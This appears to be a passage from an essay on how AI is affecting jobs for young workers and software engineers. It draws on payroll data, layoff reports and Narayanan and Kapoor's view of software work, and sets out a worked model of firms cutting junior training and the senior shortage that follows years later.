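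Education matters most, and it is the hardest result to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, in which case AI is responsible for less of the gap. Or AI may be replacing knowledge that people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

During the pandemic boom, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose relative to other jobs, by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it roughly 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level. If the boom were the only cause, the fall should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment had returned to that level. Instead, it continued for more than three years, while interest rates stopped rising and then came down.

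The decline may also be unusually large at ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national survey by the US Census Bureau. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were nearly equal, at 23 and 21 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for office crafts such as programming than for young workers in general.

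Executives' accounts are a poor guide to why jobs were cut. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examines several layoffs that press reports attributed to AI. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may be reluctant to report AI's role, and Fortune (2026) reports that Indeed partly blames AI for a doubling of the layoff rate in the information sector, to 2.4 per cent. But the payroll records also suggest that firms have adjusted through hiring rather than dismissals.

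### Deciding and checking

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason to doubt that AI will leave few people in the profession. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and answering for the result. AI has compressed the second layer, but people still do most of the work in the other two, which depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business. Even instant, perfect code writing would therefore change little. The New York Fed similarly notes that in other occupations a single task can limit how far firms automate a whole job. In its region, many more firms report retraining staff in jobs exposed to AI than reducing hiring for those jobs.

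Employment figures are consistent with this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by US Federal Reserve economists that found the number of software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. The study doesn't include people who left to work for themselves, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

Their argument also explains why some kinds of programmer have done badly for a long time. For over two decades, American statisticians have counted programmers, who mainly turn other people's specifications into code, separately from software engineers. The number of programmers has fallen throughout that period, and they earn much less than software engineers. Machines and better languages were already reducing the value of writing code before language models existed.

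The weak point is the assumption that the two ends will last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI can make a decision well, every firm will use it for that decision, and competition will move to harder ones that people still make. That has been true so far, but people could stop being better than AI at any of the decisions that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on law and professional norms to keep people accountable even then.

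If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, software earnings are unlikely to concentrate in a few engineers, because deciding what to build and being accountable for it take time with every client, which leaves work for many good engineers. They do expect some engineers to do much better than others, depending on their firm, location, seniority and how quickly they adapt, but these differences are between groups that could each be large.

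### A shortage of trained juniors

Duprey reports that Indeed's chief executive has warned of a "vicious cycle" in which employers want to hire seniors but refuse to train the juniors who would become them. The resulting shortage of seniors could in theory keep their pay high for decades.

AI weakens firms' incentive to train juniors because routine work used to cover much of the cost. Suppose a junior earns 100 a year and writes routine code worth 90, so training costs the firm 10 a year, or 30 over three years. If an agent can write the same code for almost nothing, the junior's work might be worth only 40 a year, and three years of training would cost 180. To recover that over the next five years, the firm would have to pay the trained developer 36 a year less than their work is worth, while a rival that trained nobody could offer the full amount. Each firm therefore does better by hiring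 seniors trained elsewhere, even though all firms would be better off if each trained some juniors.

A shortage of this kind takes years to develop. In a hypothetical field with 1,000 seniors, 40 retire each year and 40 people who started ten years earlier replace them. If firms start hiring 30 per cent fewer juniors, the number of seniors doesn't change for ten years. After that, only 28 people replace every 40 who retire, and ten years later there are 880 seniors. If employers still spend the same total on them, each earns about 14 per cent more.

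Reduced junior hiring can't explain the rise in senior pay since 2022, because a graduate who wasn't hired in 2023 would not have had ten years' experience until 2033. The current premium for senior workers must come from what employers need now, and it could disappear as quickly as it came if those needs change.

The later premium for seniors may also fail to appear if young people learn the craft in other ways, such as on their own projects or in small firms that agents have made possible, or if employers redesign beginners' jobs instead of abolishing them. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that employers had reduced their demand for work that AI can do. About 70 per cent of the change for senior jobs came from advertising different jobs, while a substantial part of the change for junior jobs came from rewriting the tasks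 within the same kind of job. If the new tasks include checking an agent's work and talking to clients, juniors could still acquire judgment on the job, perhaps sooner than before.

The shortage would matter only if AI still couldn't do senior work by the time the shortage arrived. Given how fast agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index, a firm that stops training today may be betting that they will do senior work well before the 2040s. If the firm is wrong, all 880 seniors in the example will earn the premium, including the mediocre ones, because employers will be short of anyone who can do the work.
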